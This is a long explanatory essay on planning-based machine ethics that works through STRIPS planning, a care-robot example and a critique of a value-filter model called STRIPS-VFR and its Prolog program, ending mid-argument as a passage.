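# Planning-Based Models of Machine Ethics

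## States, actions and plans

Machine ethics is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to make robots and software take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. These machines act among people, who often depend on them. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, discusses cases such as hospital systems that recommend treatments, the automated care of elderly patients and autonomous weapons. Researchers have implemented ethics in such machines as rules that veto proposed actions, constraints on the situations a machine may bring about, and behaviour learned from rewards. Nallur found no consensus on which ethical theory to use in a given domain or which technique best fits a given theory.

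Some researchers in machine ethics treat moral choice as a planning problem. Automated planning is the study of programs, called planners, that find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. A planner needs an explicit account of what each action requires and what it changes. Much moral reasoning needs the same account to establish what harm came about, through which act, and whether it would have come about anyway. Ordinary planners use this information only to find a plan that reaches the goal, or the most efficient such plan. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) reports that existing planning tools still give little support for ethical awareness. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) builds an agent's values into the planner itself, through a model called STRIPS-VFR that restricts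 which actions the agent may take. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) leaves the planner unchanged and tests the finished plan against ethical principles.

### STRIPS

Both models descend from STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) wrote to plan for a robot that moved about and rearranged objects. The program worked from a description of the current state of the world, a goal, and a set of operators. An operator describes an action in three parts. The precondition states what must hold before the action is possible, the add list states what becomes true, and the delete list states what stops being true. For example, the robot can push a box from one place to another only if both are at the starting place. The delete list contains the statements that they are at the starting place, and the add list contains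 the statements that they are at the destination.

An operator is a description of an action. Fikes and Nilsson kept it separate from the routine that moves the robot's wheels, so a planner can try out thousands of operators before the robot moves. This makes planning attractive for ethics, because a person or a program can examine a plan and reject it before it is carried out.

The original program described the world in formulas of first-order logic and used a theorem prover to answer questions about them. Later work mostly uses a simpler version, built from propositions. A proposition is a statement that is true or false in a given situation, such as "the patient is in pain". A state is the set of propositions true at one moment, and any proposition outside the set counts as false. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, defines a planning problem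 in this version as a tuple ⟨P, O, I, G⟩. In the notation of Wyner and colleagues, the parts are:

- P, a finite set of propositions.
- O, a set of operators. Each operator is itself a tuple ⟨x, y, z, t⟩, where x holds the propositions that must be true beforehand, y those that must be false, z is the add list and t the delete list.
- I, the initial state, which is a subset of P.
- G, the goal, a pair ⟨N, M⟩. A state satisfies the goal if every proposition in N is true in it and every proposition in M is false.

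The successor function, succ, takes a state and an operator and returns the next state. Its type is succ: 2^P × O → 2^P, where 2^P stands for the set of all subsets of P, and so for all the states one could write down. For a state S and an operator o = ⟨x, y, z, t⟩:

succ(S, o) = (S \ t) ∪ z, if x ⊆ S and y ∩ S = ∅

succ(S, o) = S, otherwise

If an action's preconditions hold, performing it removes the propositions on its delete list from the state and adds those on its add list. No operator may add and delete the same proposition, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. The second line follows Bylander's convention that an agent may attempt an impossible action, but the attempt changes nothing. Lindner and colleagues normally reject any sequence that contains an inapplicable action, but they use Bylander's rule when they ask what would have happened if the agent had left something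 out.

The equation leaves propositions on neither list unchanged. This rule, called inertia, addressed a practical difficulty known as the frame problem. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for everything an action left unchanged, such as the positions of objects when the robot moved. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed in *STRIPS*, a technical note on the unfinished program, to name only what an action affects and assume that the rest remains valid.

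A plan is a sequence of actions, written [o₁, o₂, …], that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal. Each action's preconditions must hold when that action is taken. Classical planning also makes some strong assumptions: only the agent's actions change the state, every action has a predictable outcome, and the agent can observe the whole state (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*).

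### A care robot and a locked cabinet

Suppose a care robot attends a patient who is in pain. The painkiller is in a locked medicine cabinet, and the robot has the key. Five propositions are enough to describe the situation: *pain* (the patient is in pain), *locked* (the cabinet is locked), *open* (the cabinet is open), *key* (the robot has the key) and *dosed* (the patient has had today's dose). The robot can take two actions.

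unlock = ⟨{key, locked}, ∅, {open}, {locked}⟩

give = ⟨{pain, open}, {dosed}, {dosed}, {pain}⟩

The robot can unlock the cabinet only if it has the key and the cabinet is locked. It can give the drug only if the patient is in pain, the cabinet is open, and the patient has not already had a dose. The initial state is I = {pain, locked, key}. The goal is G = ⟨∅, {pain}⟩, which means that nothing in particular has to be true at the end, but *pain* has to be false. The plan [unlock, give] runs as follows.

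| Step | Change | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | {pain, locked, key} |
| unlock | delete *locked*, add *open* | {pain, key, open} |
| give | delete *pain*, add *dosed* | {key, open, dosed} |

The final state does not contain *pain*, so the plan reaches the goal. The reverse order fails because the cabinet is not open at the start, so trying to give the drug changes nothing. Unlocking the cabinet afterwards leads to {pain, key, open}, which still contains *pain*.

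In the final state, the robot still has the key because neither action removes it, and the cabinet is still open because no action closes it and the goal does not require it to be closed. An open drug cabinet is a hazard on a ward with confused patients, but the plan is faultless by the standards of classical planning. Whether a moral test can catch the hazard depends partly on the modeller. If the modeller had left out *open* and made giving the drug require only that *locked* be false, the final state would have been {key, dosed}, which contains no proposition about the open cabinet.

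### Richer descriptions

*Locked* and *open* exclude each other, but the STRIPS tuple allows states that contain both, as eight of the 32 subsets of the five propositions do. Wyner and colleagues handle this by listing incompatible pairs. Another remedy is the formalism SAS+, which uses variables with several possible values in place of true-or-false propositions. Bäckström and Nebel (1995), in *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning*, present it as a slight variation on STRIPS. In their example of a coffee machine, one variable stands for the contents of the cup and has the values nothing, espresso and cappuccino. The medicine cabinet could likewise be a single variable with the values locked, closed and open. A fact is then a variable together with a value, such as cabinet = open, and giving the variable a new value replaces the old one. Bäckström and Nebel grant that a set of ordinary propositions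 can imitate such a variable, but they find many applications easier to describe with the variables.

An action can have different effects in different states. For example, giving the painkiller also causes a rash if the patient is allergic to it. A conditional effect represents this by making *rash* true after the action if *allergic* was true before it. Unlike a precondition, this condition does not have to be true for the robot to act. The robot can give the drug to any patient in pain, and the allergy affects only whether the patient gets a rash.

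Adding exogenous events to the model removes the assumption that nothing happens unless the agent acts. Lindner and colleagues assign each event one or more time points. If the event's preconditions hold at such a point, it occurs automatically just after the agent's action. They model the runaway trolley in the trolley problem as an event of this kind. They also give the agent an empty action, ε, which has no preconditions or effects, so that a plan can include waiting. Suppose that a patient collapses if still in pain after the second step. The plan [unlock, give] removes the pain in time. If the robot waits for one step and follows [ε, unlock, give], the patient collapses before receiving the drug, and the final state is {key, open, dosed, collapsed}, which still satisfies the goal. The patient also collapses if the robot does nothing, because Lindner and colleagues extend short plans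 with empty actions until the last event's time point has passed.

Most planners read their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which Balyo and colleagues call the de facto standard. A committee of planning researchers, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, designed it for a planning competition, so that different programs could work on the same problems. A PDDL domain describes the kinds of facts and actions that exist in some setting, and a PDDL problem adds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL the action of giving the drug, allergy included, looks like this:

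```
(:action give
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (pain) (open) (not (dosed)))
  :effect (and (dosed) (not (pain))
               (when (allergic) (rash))))
```

Actions have no separate delete list; an action makes the fact "pain" false through the effect "not pain". Ghallab and colleagues intended the language to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do. This physics does not include how good or bad a fact is, so models of machine ethics have to add that separately. Lindner and colleagues, for example, add a function u that assigns a number, called moral utility, to each fact and each of the agent's actions. A negative number means that the fact or action is morally bad, zero that it is indifferent, and a positive number that it is good.

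### How hard the questions are

Whether a problem has a plan and whether a given plan is morally permissible are both yes-or-no questions. Computer scientists classify such questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input. A question is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A question is co-NP-complete if every "no" answer has a counterexample that a program can check in polynomial time and the question is at least as hard as any other with that property. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as PSPACE-complete if a polynomial amount of memory is enough to answer it and every other PSPACE-complete question reduces to it in polynomial time.

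Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, even if no operator has more than two preconditions and two effects. The problem is hard because even the shortest plan can be very long. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan always has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, since a longer one would pass through some state twice. That limit is 31 steps for the care robot's five propositions and more than a thousand trillion for fifty. Moral tests of finished plans vary just as widely in difficulty, and those that Lindner and colleagues study include examples from all three classes.

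### Where a moral judgement can attach

Consequentialist theories judge an act by its consequences, while deontological theories judge it by the kind of act it is, whatever its consequences. To represent either view, a planning model must attach ratings or conditions to something in its formalism. The four candidates are propositions, actions, changes from one state to another, and plans.

The proposition is the smallest unit to which a planning model can assign moral value. For example, a model can rate *pain* as bad regardless of who caused it or how long it has lasted. Wyner and colleagues rate each proposition against values such as privacy or security. In STRIPS, an action's consequences are the propositions it adds and deletes, so rating propositions suits consequentialism well.

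A rating on the action itself can add information that the four lists may lack. For a robot, handing a patient a pill and hiding it in the patient's soup could have exactly the same preconditions and effects, unless the modeller included a proposition about deception. Someone who thinks hiding the pill is wrong in itself can give that action a negative number directly. Lindner and colleagues permit this and deliberately do not require an action's number to agree with the numbers of its effects.

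Judging a change means comparing the state before with the state after. Only the full step from {pain, key, open} to {key, open, dosed} shows that the robot relieved a severe pain, since the final state would be the same if it had given a painkiller to someone who never needed it. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon take this approach in the AATS+V formalism, in which a transition between states promotes or demotes a value. Wyner and colleagues object that such a verdict covers the states as wholes and leaves it unclear which propositions it rests on. The objection has some force here, because a bare verdict that the change promotes well-being would not separate the relief from the hazard. Between the first state and the last, the robot's plan removes *pain* and *locked* and adds *open* and *dosed*, and the verdict covers all four changes together.

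Finally, a judgement can apply to the whole plan. Unlocking the cabinet, taken alone, makes matters worse because the patient is still in pain and anyone can now reach the drugs. A robot that had to justify each step by the state it immediately produced would never give the drug. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about utilitarian reasoning, which, applied to each action separately, would forbid any action that temporarily lowers utility, even one needed for a much better outcome. They therefore propose judging the entire plan, and perhaps its alternatives as well.

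## Sorting propositions into acceptable and unacceptable

Before planning begins, Wyner and colleagues sort every proposition in the model into those an agent can accept given its values and those it cannot. Values here are abstract concepts such as privacy, security or freedom.

### The value filter

The sorting uses two functions. AgentValueToWeight takes an agent and a value and returns a weight for how important the value is to that agent in general. The weights on all the values make up the agent's value profile. AgentValuePropWeight takes an agent, a value and a proposition and returns the weight that the agent assigns to the proposition on that value. For a single agent, let s(v) be its standard on value v, taken from the profile, and r(p, v) be its rating of proposition p on v.

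All these weights come from one finite, ordered scale, with an extra symbol, "?", for a weight that is indeterminate. Definition 1 of the paper gives the set of acceptable propositions, propBaseClean:

propBaseClean = {p | for every value v, not (r(p, v) < s(v))}

A proposition is unacceptable if it falls below the agent's standard on any value, and acceptable otherwise. In an example from Wyner and colleagues, an agent with a low standard for taste drinks both good and bad coffee, while an agent with a high standard drinks only good coffee.

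Suppose the care robot has a standard of 2 on both well-being and security. It rates *pain* 0 on well-being and *open* 1 on security, and all its other ratings are either "?" or at least 2. Then *pain* and *open* are unacceptable, and *locked*, *key* and *dosed* are acceptable. The filter accounts for the hazard of the open cabinet, which the classical plan's goal did not. It also creates a problem, because the robot has to open the cabinet to relieve the pain and STRIPS-VFR forbids actions that add unacceptable propositions.

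The paper's Example 1 has four propositions and two values, Q and P, which could be privacy and law enforcement. The agent's standard is 1 on Q and 2 on P.

| Proposition | Rating on Q (standard 1) | Rating on P (standard 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 1 | fails on P |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| p3 | 3 | 2 | passes |
| p4 | 1 | 3 | passes |

So propBaseClean is {p2, p3, p4}. p4 passes on Q because a rating equal to the standard is enough. If the agent raised its standard on P to 3, only p4 would remain.

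In the sentence accompanying the example, the paper describes Q as the value with the higher requirements and P as the one with the lower, which reverses the numbers. The numbers are the ones to follow, because Wyner and colleagues use them in their Prolog program for checking the model, and p1 is again unacceptable in the program's planning example. If the two standards were swapped, p1 would pass and p4 would fail. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version of the filter, which Zurek and Wyner (2022) used in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict* to model how people select the facts they argue from. There the agent's standard is 3 on Q and −2 on P, so a nearly identical sentence is correct. The earlier paper also explains that a proposition with a negative rating counts against the value, so an agent with a standard of −2 tolerates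 propositions mildly opposed to that value.

The slip does not affect the formalism, because the filter never compares a weight on Q with a weight on P. Doubling every weight on Q, in both the standard and the ratings, would not change the sorting. This makes "importance" a slightly misleading name for what the value profile contains. A high weight on P only causes more propositions to fail on P, and does not give P priority over Q when the two conflict.

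### Thresholds without trade-offs

The idea of values as standards comes from psychology. Wyner and colleagues trace their approach, by way of earlier computer models, to Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which identifies ten broad values that people hold across cultures, among them security, benevolence, power and hedonism. Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share, including that people use them as standards for judging actions, people and events, and that each person ranks them by importance. These two features have rough counterparts in the filter. But Schwartz also holds that almost any action bears on several values at once, and that people decide by trading competing values off against one another. He arranges the ten values in a circle to show which tend to conflict, as power does with universalism. The filter represents neither the trade-offs nor the circle.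 Such omissions are not unusual. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 articles and found that many of those that cite Schwartz use only some of his ten values, although a few recent ones model the relations between them.

The more direct ancestor is a model that Tomasz Zurek published in 2017. *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* (Zurek and Mokkas, 2021) summarises it with the example of John, who is thirsty in a bar and cares about happiness and frugality. John has what Zurek calls an abstract goal, which is a minimum level for each value. Staying thirsty falls below the minimum for happiness, and two lagers cost too much to meet the minimum for frugality. One lager meets both minimums, so John orders one.

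Besides these minimums, Zurek's model could represent John as preferring the lager on balance, because the gain in happiness mattered more to him than the loss in frugality. Zurek and Mokkas calculated such preferences by scoring each value between 0 and 1 and combining the scores with the rule x + y − xy. An evening at home that scores 0.5 on productivity and 0.4 on saving money gets 0.7 overall, and a party that scores 0.6 on fun and 0.4 on friendship gets 0.76, so the agent goes to the party. They left for later work a flexible threshold that would allow a small loss on one value in return for a large gain on another. The 2024 filter uses only the fixed minimums from this earlier work.

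In Zurek's model, each proposition stands for an entire state of affairs, and exactly one is true at a time. If two things can be true together, the modeller has to add a third state for the combination. Zurek and Mokkas concede that this may cause a "combinatorial explosion", though they expect the impossible combinations to drop out. Wyner and colleagues describe a state as a set of propositions and rate each proposition rather than the whole state. For the care robot's five propositions and two values, this takes ten ratings, while rating all 32 subsets would take 64. The difference grows quickly with the number of propositions, but the combinations themselves are left unrated.

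### What passes and what fails

The definition requires ratings to be "not below" the standard. Wyner and colleagues stipulate that any comparison with "?", the indeterminate rating, is false, so a proposition with this rating is never below the standard and always passes. If the definition instead required every rating to be "at least" as high as the standard, it would sort the numbered ratings in the same way but reject every "?".

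Accepting a "?" is sensible where it means that a value has nothing to do with the proposition. Whether the robot has a key is irrelevant to most values, and hardly any proposition could pass if it needed a good rating on all of them. But a modeller may also leave a "?" where nobody has thought about the question. If someone adds the proposition *collapsed* to the care robot's vocabulary and leaves it unrated, the model treats the patient's collapse as acceptable. The Prolog program accepts a proposition if it finds no rating below the standard, so a proposition with no ratings at all passes, even without a "?". The modeller could fix most of this problem by using one symbol for "irrelevant", which passes, and another for "not yet rated", which fails until somebody supplies a number.

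A surplus on one value cannot make up for a shortfall on another. In Example 1, p1 exceeds the standard on Q by one but misses the standard on P by one, and it would be unacceptable even with the highest possible rating on Q. Suppose a hospital's software has a standard of 2 on privacy and rates *records shared* at 1. Sending a patient's records to an ambulance crew may save her life, but no rating on well-being can make *records shared* acceptable. People want this rigidity for some values, and would think badly of a hospital that sold patients' records whenever the price was high enough. It is much less plausible as a general rule, because a trivial shortfall on a minor value has the same effect as an enormous one on a major value. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict and chosen for formal convenience, and they mention more lenient versions in other work.

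Finally, two incompatible propositions can both pass. If the robot lowered its standard on security to 1, both *open* and *locked* would be acceptable. Wyner and colleagues allow this and separately require that states and goals contain no incompatible pair. It is reasonable to find each of two alternatives acceptable, but as a result propBaseClean only lists propositions that are acceptable individually. It does not determine which combinations are permitted or describe a situation the agent could bring about.

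### Equal treatment

Suppose Ann and Ben do the same work and each may get a bonus. There are four outcomes: neither gets one, both do, only Ann does, or only Ben does. A person who cares about equal treatment may think both equal outcomes are better than both unequal ones. Others will object that withholding Ann's bonus because Ben has none helps nobody. A model of moral choice ought to be able to represent the egalitarian view, whether or not that view is right.

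A model that scores an outcome by adding up numbers for its facts cannot do so. Let a be the number for Ann's getting a bonus and a′ the number for her not getting one, let b and b′ be the same for Ben, and let c be the total for everything else, which is the same in all four outcomes. Then:

u(neither) + u(both) = (a′ + b′ + c) + (a + b + c)

u(Ann only) + u(Ben only) = (a + b′ + c) + (a′ + b + c)

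The right-hand sides contain the same terms because the two equal outcomes together contain the same facts as the two unequal ones, paired differently. Therefore u(neither) + u(both) = u(Ann only) + u(Ben only). If each equal outcome had a higher score than each unequal one, the first sum would be larger than the second, so no choice of numbers can rank both equal outcomes above both unequal ones.

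The filter does not add, so it requires a separate proof. We call a state acceptable if every proposition in it is acceptable, and we assume that every proposition not about the bonuses is acceptable. The propositions *ann* and *ben* are that Ann gets her bonus and that Ben gets his.

1. Suppose that the state in which both get a bonus is acceptable. It contains *ann* and *ben*, so both propositions are in propBaseClean.
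2. The state in which only Ann gets one contains *ann* and nothing else that could fail. It is therefore acceptable.
3. By the same reasoning, so is the state in which only Ben gets one.

An agent that accepts equal bonuses must therefore accept unequal ones. The proof does not use ratings or standards, so it holds for every value profile, including one with a value called "equality". Adding propositions for *not* getting a bonus does not help either. If both equal outcomes are acceptable, all four propositions pass, and the unequal outcomes are made up of the same four. With only *ann* and *ben*, there are sixteen ways to divide the four outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, but the filter can produce only four, one for each subset of {*ann*, *ben*} that passes.

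*A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling, 2021) argues that an additive model of reasons can handle cases in which either of two factors is enough to require an act, or cases in which both are needed, but not both kinds of case. The filter has a related limit, since it can reject as unacceptable every state that contains either of two propositions, but it cannot reject only the states that contain both.

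Sometimes the planning model can represent the harm of a combination as a separate proposition. Two sedatives may each be safe alone but dangerous together because they cause a further event, such as the patient's breathing slowing. A conditional effect can add the proposition *slow breathing* when the robot gives the second drug, and the agent can rate that proposition like any other. In Ann and Ben's case there is no further event, because the inequality is the combination of her having a bonus and his having none.

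### A proposition for the combination

The obvious fix is to add a proposition, *unequal*, that is true when exactly one of the two has a bonus, and to rate it below the standard. The model allows this because Wyner and colleagues leave open whether a proposition is atomic or complex. Only the two equal outcomes then pass.

The cost appears in the actions. STRIPS does not know what "unequal" means, so every action that affects a bonus has to keep the proposition up to date. Giving Ann a bonus makes *unequal* true if Ben has none and false if he has one, and in plain STRIPS this takes two operators:

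giveAnnFirst = ⟨∅, {ann, ben}, {ann, unequal}, ∅⟩

giveAnnSecond = ⟨{ben}, {ann}, {ann}, {unequal}⟩

Ben needs two more operators. Suppose there are n employees and *unequal* is true whenever some have a bonus and others do not. Each employee then needs one operator for the case in which all the others already have a bonus, and one for each colleague who might still lack one. That makes n² operators instead of n, or 100 for a staff of ten. Conditional effects shorten the text, but the modeller still has to get every case right. If a manager can withdraw Ben's bonus and the modeller forgot to make that action update *unequal*, the proposition stays false by inertia and an unequal state passes the filter.

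Giving either of the two a bonus first adds *unequal*, so an agent under STRIPS-VFR could never pay them one after the other and would need a single action that pays both. Some planning languages let the modeller define *unequal* by a rule, which the planner evaluates in each state. Actions then don't have to add or delete *unequal*, but a test that checks only add lists will miss it.

*Unequal* is probably not the only combination that matters. There are 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more among n propositions, which is 26 for the care robot's five propositions and more than a million for twenty. Rating them all would bring back the explosion that Zurek and Mokkas worried about. In practice a modeller would rate only the few that seem morally important, which is probably good enough for a narrow task. But someone has to identify those combinations in advance, and the filter does not help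 with that.

### Organic unities and holism about reasons

Philosophers met this problem long before computer scientists did. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In his example, consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, even though the object has little or no value if nobody perceives it, and consciousness alone seems to have little value, since people are conscious of all sorts of indifferent things. Moore called such wholes organic. He still held that each part has the same value in every whole it belongs to, and that the difference lies in the whole.

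The repair with *unequal* follows Moore's pattern. It keeps the rating of Ann's bonus the same whatever happens to Ben and assigns the badness of the combination to a separate item.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, explains such cases differently. He thinks the value of the part itself changes with its surroundings, so Ann's bonus could be good when Ben has one and bad when he doesn't. He also holds this view about reasons. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, describes holism about reasons as the doctrine that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Likewise, it is usually considerate to wipe a person's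 brow, but the fact that it would be considerate is no reason to wipe a torturer's. In a passage quoted in *A Holist Balance Scale*, Dancy compares the opposite view to a kitchen scale, on which a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is in the pan.

A proposition's rating in the filter does not depend on the state in which it is true, because the function r takes only an agent, a value and a proposition. Following Dancy would require r(p, v, S), where S is the state. The agent could then rate *ann* below the standard when *ben* is false and above it when *ben* is true, without maintaining an extra proposition. But it would need a different propBaseClean list for each state, instead of a single list that it can draw up before planning.

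Brown and Fletcher disagree about whether Moore's approach is simpler than Dancy's. Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, prefers Moore's because it gives each thing one value, while Dancy's needlessly gives it many. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, replies that Moore's approach avoids multiplying values only by multiplying the objects that have them. In his example, A takes pleasure in the belief that B admires him. The pleasure is worth +5, and B's attitude is worth +5 if it is admiration, 0 if it is indifference and −5 if it is loathing. Simple addition would give totals of 10, 5 and 0. Fletcher supposes that the right values for the wholes are 20, 3 and −10. A follower of Moore can reach these only by treating the three combinations as three separate objects, each with its own value, whereas Dancy needs one object with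 three values. Fletcher concludes that the two approaches are equally simple, and he thinks Dancy's may be truer to what people take themselves to be judging.

State-dependent ratings suit a planner slightly better than extra propositions, because extra propositions complicate the description of what actions do, and an error there makes the states themselves wrong. State-dependent ratings leave that description alone and confine the complexity to the moral part of the model, where it is easier to inspect. They are also less unusual than Dancy's philosophy might suggest. Defenders of principles point out that a reason can vary with context in a regular way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains. If a finite list of conditions determines when Ann's bonus counts as good or bad, a programmer can write the list down, much as a conditional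 effect lists when a drug causes a rash. The difficulty is serious only if no such list exists, as the more radical particularists suspect.

Other defenders of fixed moral reasons deny that reasons vary at all. Some expand a reason until it holds everywhere, so that "I promised" becomes "I promised, freely, to do something that is not immoral". Dancy answers that the absence of duress allows the promise to count in favour of the act but is not itself part of the reason. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues instead that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate and depend on others that do not vary. For example, causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. On this view, it was a mistake to rate Ann's bonus. A modeller should rate propositions about what matters, which is how well off people are and how fairly someone treats them, and leave the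 bonus itself at "?". The rule that indeterminate ratings pass would then be the correct treatment of most ordinary facts, although it looked careless in the case of the collapsed patient.

Crisp's claim that suffering always counts against an act is the best philosophical defence of fixed ratings, but it supports less than the filter requires. It allows something else to count more heavily in the act's favour. A vet who gives a dog a painful injection to cure an infection causes suffering but acts well. In the filter, a rating below the standard makes a proposition unacceptable whatever else is true. To let the vet proceed, the agent would have to lower its standard enough to accept the dog's pain, and it would then accept the same pain from an injection that cures nothing.

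## Permitting actions by what they add and remove

The value filter gives an agent a list of acceptable propositions, propBaseClean. STRIPS-VFR (Value-based Formal Reasoning) uses this list to restrict the goals the agent may have and the operators it may use. The result is an ordinary STRIPS problem, so any classical planner can work on it. In the formulas below, B is the set of unacceptable propositions, those in P but not in propBaseClean.

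### The four definitions

Definition 3 restricts the goal ⟨N, M⟩. N is the set of propositions that must be true at the end. It may contain only acceptable propositions, and no two of them may be incompatible. Wyner and colleagues describe N as what the agent "wants" and M as what it doesn't want, although the definition puts no condition on M. The care robot's goal, ⟨∅, {pain}⟩, satisfies the definition because N is empty.

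Definition 4 concerns the operators. An agent may use an operator ⟨x, y, z, t⟩ only if

z ⊆ propBaseClean

Everything the action makes true must be acceptable. The preconditions x and y and the delete list t stay the same. The paper's examples show that the agent discards the whole operator if any proposition on its add list is unacceptable. The notation alone could also mean that the agent keeps every operator and removes only the unacceptable propositions from its add list, but the robot would then plan as if its actions had no bad effects.

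Definition 5 revises the successor function to succ: 2^P × O_agent → 2^P, where O_agent is the set of operators that remain after applying Definition 4. The function calculates the next state as before.

These restrictions give a simple guarantee. If an agent in state S performs a permitted action whose preconditions hold, then

succ(S, o) ∩ B = ((S \ t) ∪ z) ∩ B = (S \ t) ∩ B ⊆ S ∩ B

The second step holds because z contains nothing from B. Any unacceptable proposition that is true after the action was therefore already true before it. An agent that starts in a wholly acceptable state stays in acceptable states throughout the plan, provided that no exogenous event interferes. This includes intermediate states, so the care robot may not open the cabinet even for the moment it takes to fetch the drug. Since no permitted action can make an unacceptable proposition true, the only otherwise reachable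 goals that Definition 3 rules out are those of keeping an unacceptable proposition true.

So far the agent may leave bad things alone. Wyner and colleagues start from a stronger intuition, that an agent acts to make the world more compatible with its values than it was before. Definition 6 describes a set of actions, O⁺, that also clean up. An action belongs to it if, for every proposition α,

if α ∈ x and α ∈ B, then α ∈ t

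An action that requires something unacceptable to be true must also make it false (x ∩ B ⊆ t). Such an action may remove only some of the unacceptable propositions, because those that are not among its preconditions can remain true.

### Example 3

The paper's Example 3 uses the four propositions from Example 1, of which only p1 is unacceptable. The initial state is {p1, p2}, the goal is ⟨{p4}, ∅⟩, and there are three operators:

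O1 = ⟨{p1, p2}, ∅, {p3}, {p1}⟩

O2 = ⟨{p2}, ∅, {p3}, ∅⟩

O3 = ⟨{p3}, ∅, {p4}, ∅⟩

O3 is the only way to get p4, and it needs p3, which either O1 or O2 can supply.

| Plan | Start | After O1 or O2 | After O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [O1, O3] | {p1, p2} | {p2, p3} | {p2, p3, p4} |
| [O2, O3] | {p1, p2} | {p1, p2, p3} | {p1, p2, p3, p4} |

Both plans reach the goal, and Definition 4 permits both because the operators add only p3 and p4. But O1 deletes p1, while O2 and O3 do not mention it, so p1 persists by inertia in the plan [O2, O3]. Wyner and colleagues call the result "subideal" from the agent's perspective, though the model still allows it.

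They count two available plans, which is correct for two-step plans. Longer plans also exist. For example, [O2, O3, O1] reaches the goal and then removes p1, but the agent has no reason to take that last step because the goal ⟨{p4}, ∅⟩ already holds.

Definition 6 does not distinguish between the two plans either. O1 satisfies it "positively", in the paper's terms, because it requires p1 and then deletes it. O2 and O3 satisfy it "vacuously" because their preconditions contain nothing unacceptable. The paper's example of an action that fails the definition is O1' = ⟨{p1, p2}, ∅, {p3}, ∅⟩, which requires p1 and leaves it true.

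They then add another operator:

O3' = ⟨{p3}, ∅, {p1, p4}, ∅⟩

In plain STRIPS, this creates two more two-step plans, [O1, O3'] and [O2, O3']. In [O1, O3'], the agent removes p1 and then adds it back. STRIPS-VFR bars O3' because its add list contains p1, so the agent has the same plans as before.

The plan [O2, O3'] passes through exactly the same states as [O2, O3], because p1 is true throughout and adding it again changes nothing. Definition 4 nevertheless forbids [O2, O3'] and permits [O2, O3]. This is defensible as a policy, since O3' would bring about p1 in any state that lacked it, and an agent that never uses O3' will never do so. But Definition 4 then forbids an action for what it would add in general, regardless of what difference it makes in a particular plan.

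### The Prolog program

Wyner and colleagues implemented the model in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the system searches for answers to a query. The ratings, standards and operators are facts, with each operator written as four lists. The rule ethOper selects the operators whose add lists contain only acceptable propositions, as Definition 4 requires. The rule ethMove checks the preconditions and calculates the next state. The rule ethPlan repeats these moves until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal.

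The paper reports three queries. The first checks whether an ethical plan leads from [p1, p2] to [p2, p3, p4], and the program returns "true". The second requests all ethical plans from [p1, p2], and the program returns two. The third repeats this request with O3' added to the operators, and the program still returns two. In the printed code, the plans returned are only final states, because ethPlan keeps no record of the actions along the way. A user would learn that the agent can end up in {p2, p3, p4} or {p1, p2, p3, p4}, but would have to work out the steps separately.

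The printed code has no rule for Definition 6 and does not check the goal against Definition 3. Its rule ethMove also adds a restriction that is absent from the definitions, rejecting any move whose new state is contained in the old one. This stops the program from repeating an action that changes nothing, but it also blocks every move that only removes propositions. From {p1, p2, p3}, for example, O1 leads to {p2, p3}, so the program rejects that move and never finds the plan [O2, O3, O1]. It would also reject an action whose only effect was to end a patient's pain. The restriction does not prevent all endless searches either, since two actions that undo each other, such as locking and unlocking a cabinet, each add something new every time. Checking moves against a list of states already visited instead would solve both problems.

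The program shows that the definitions are precise enough to run. It has only four propositions and a handful of operators, and was not meant to test anything larger.

### One action, two verdicts

Applying the definitions to a few other small cases reveals three problems that the paper does not discuss, one of which already appears in Example 3. From {p1, p2}, O2 and O1' both lead to {p1, p2, p3} and leave p1 unchanged. But O2 passes Definition 6 and O1' fails it, because only O1' has p1 in its precondition. O2 is possible in every state where O1' is, and it has the same result there. A modeller whose action fails the test can therefore often make it pass by describing its preconditions less fully.

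The same thing happens with the care robot. Suppose somebody has left the medicine cabinet open, so the robot does not need to unlock it. Its action for giving the drug was

give = ⟨{pain, open}, {dosed}, {dosed}, {pain}⟩

Definition 4 permits this, since *dosed* is acceptable. Definition 6 fails it, because *open* is an unacceptable precondition and giving the drug does not shut the cabinet. But the modeller could just as well have written that the cabinet must not be locked:

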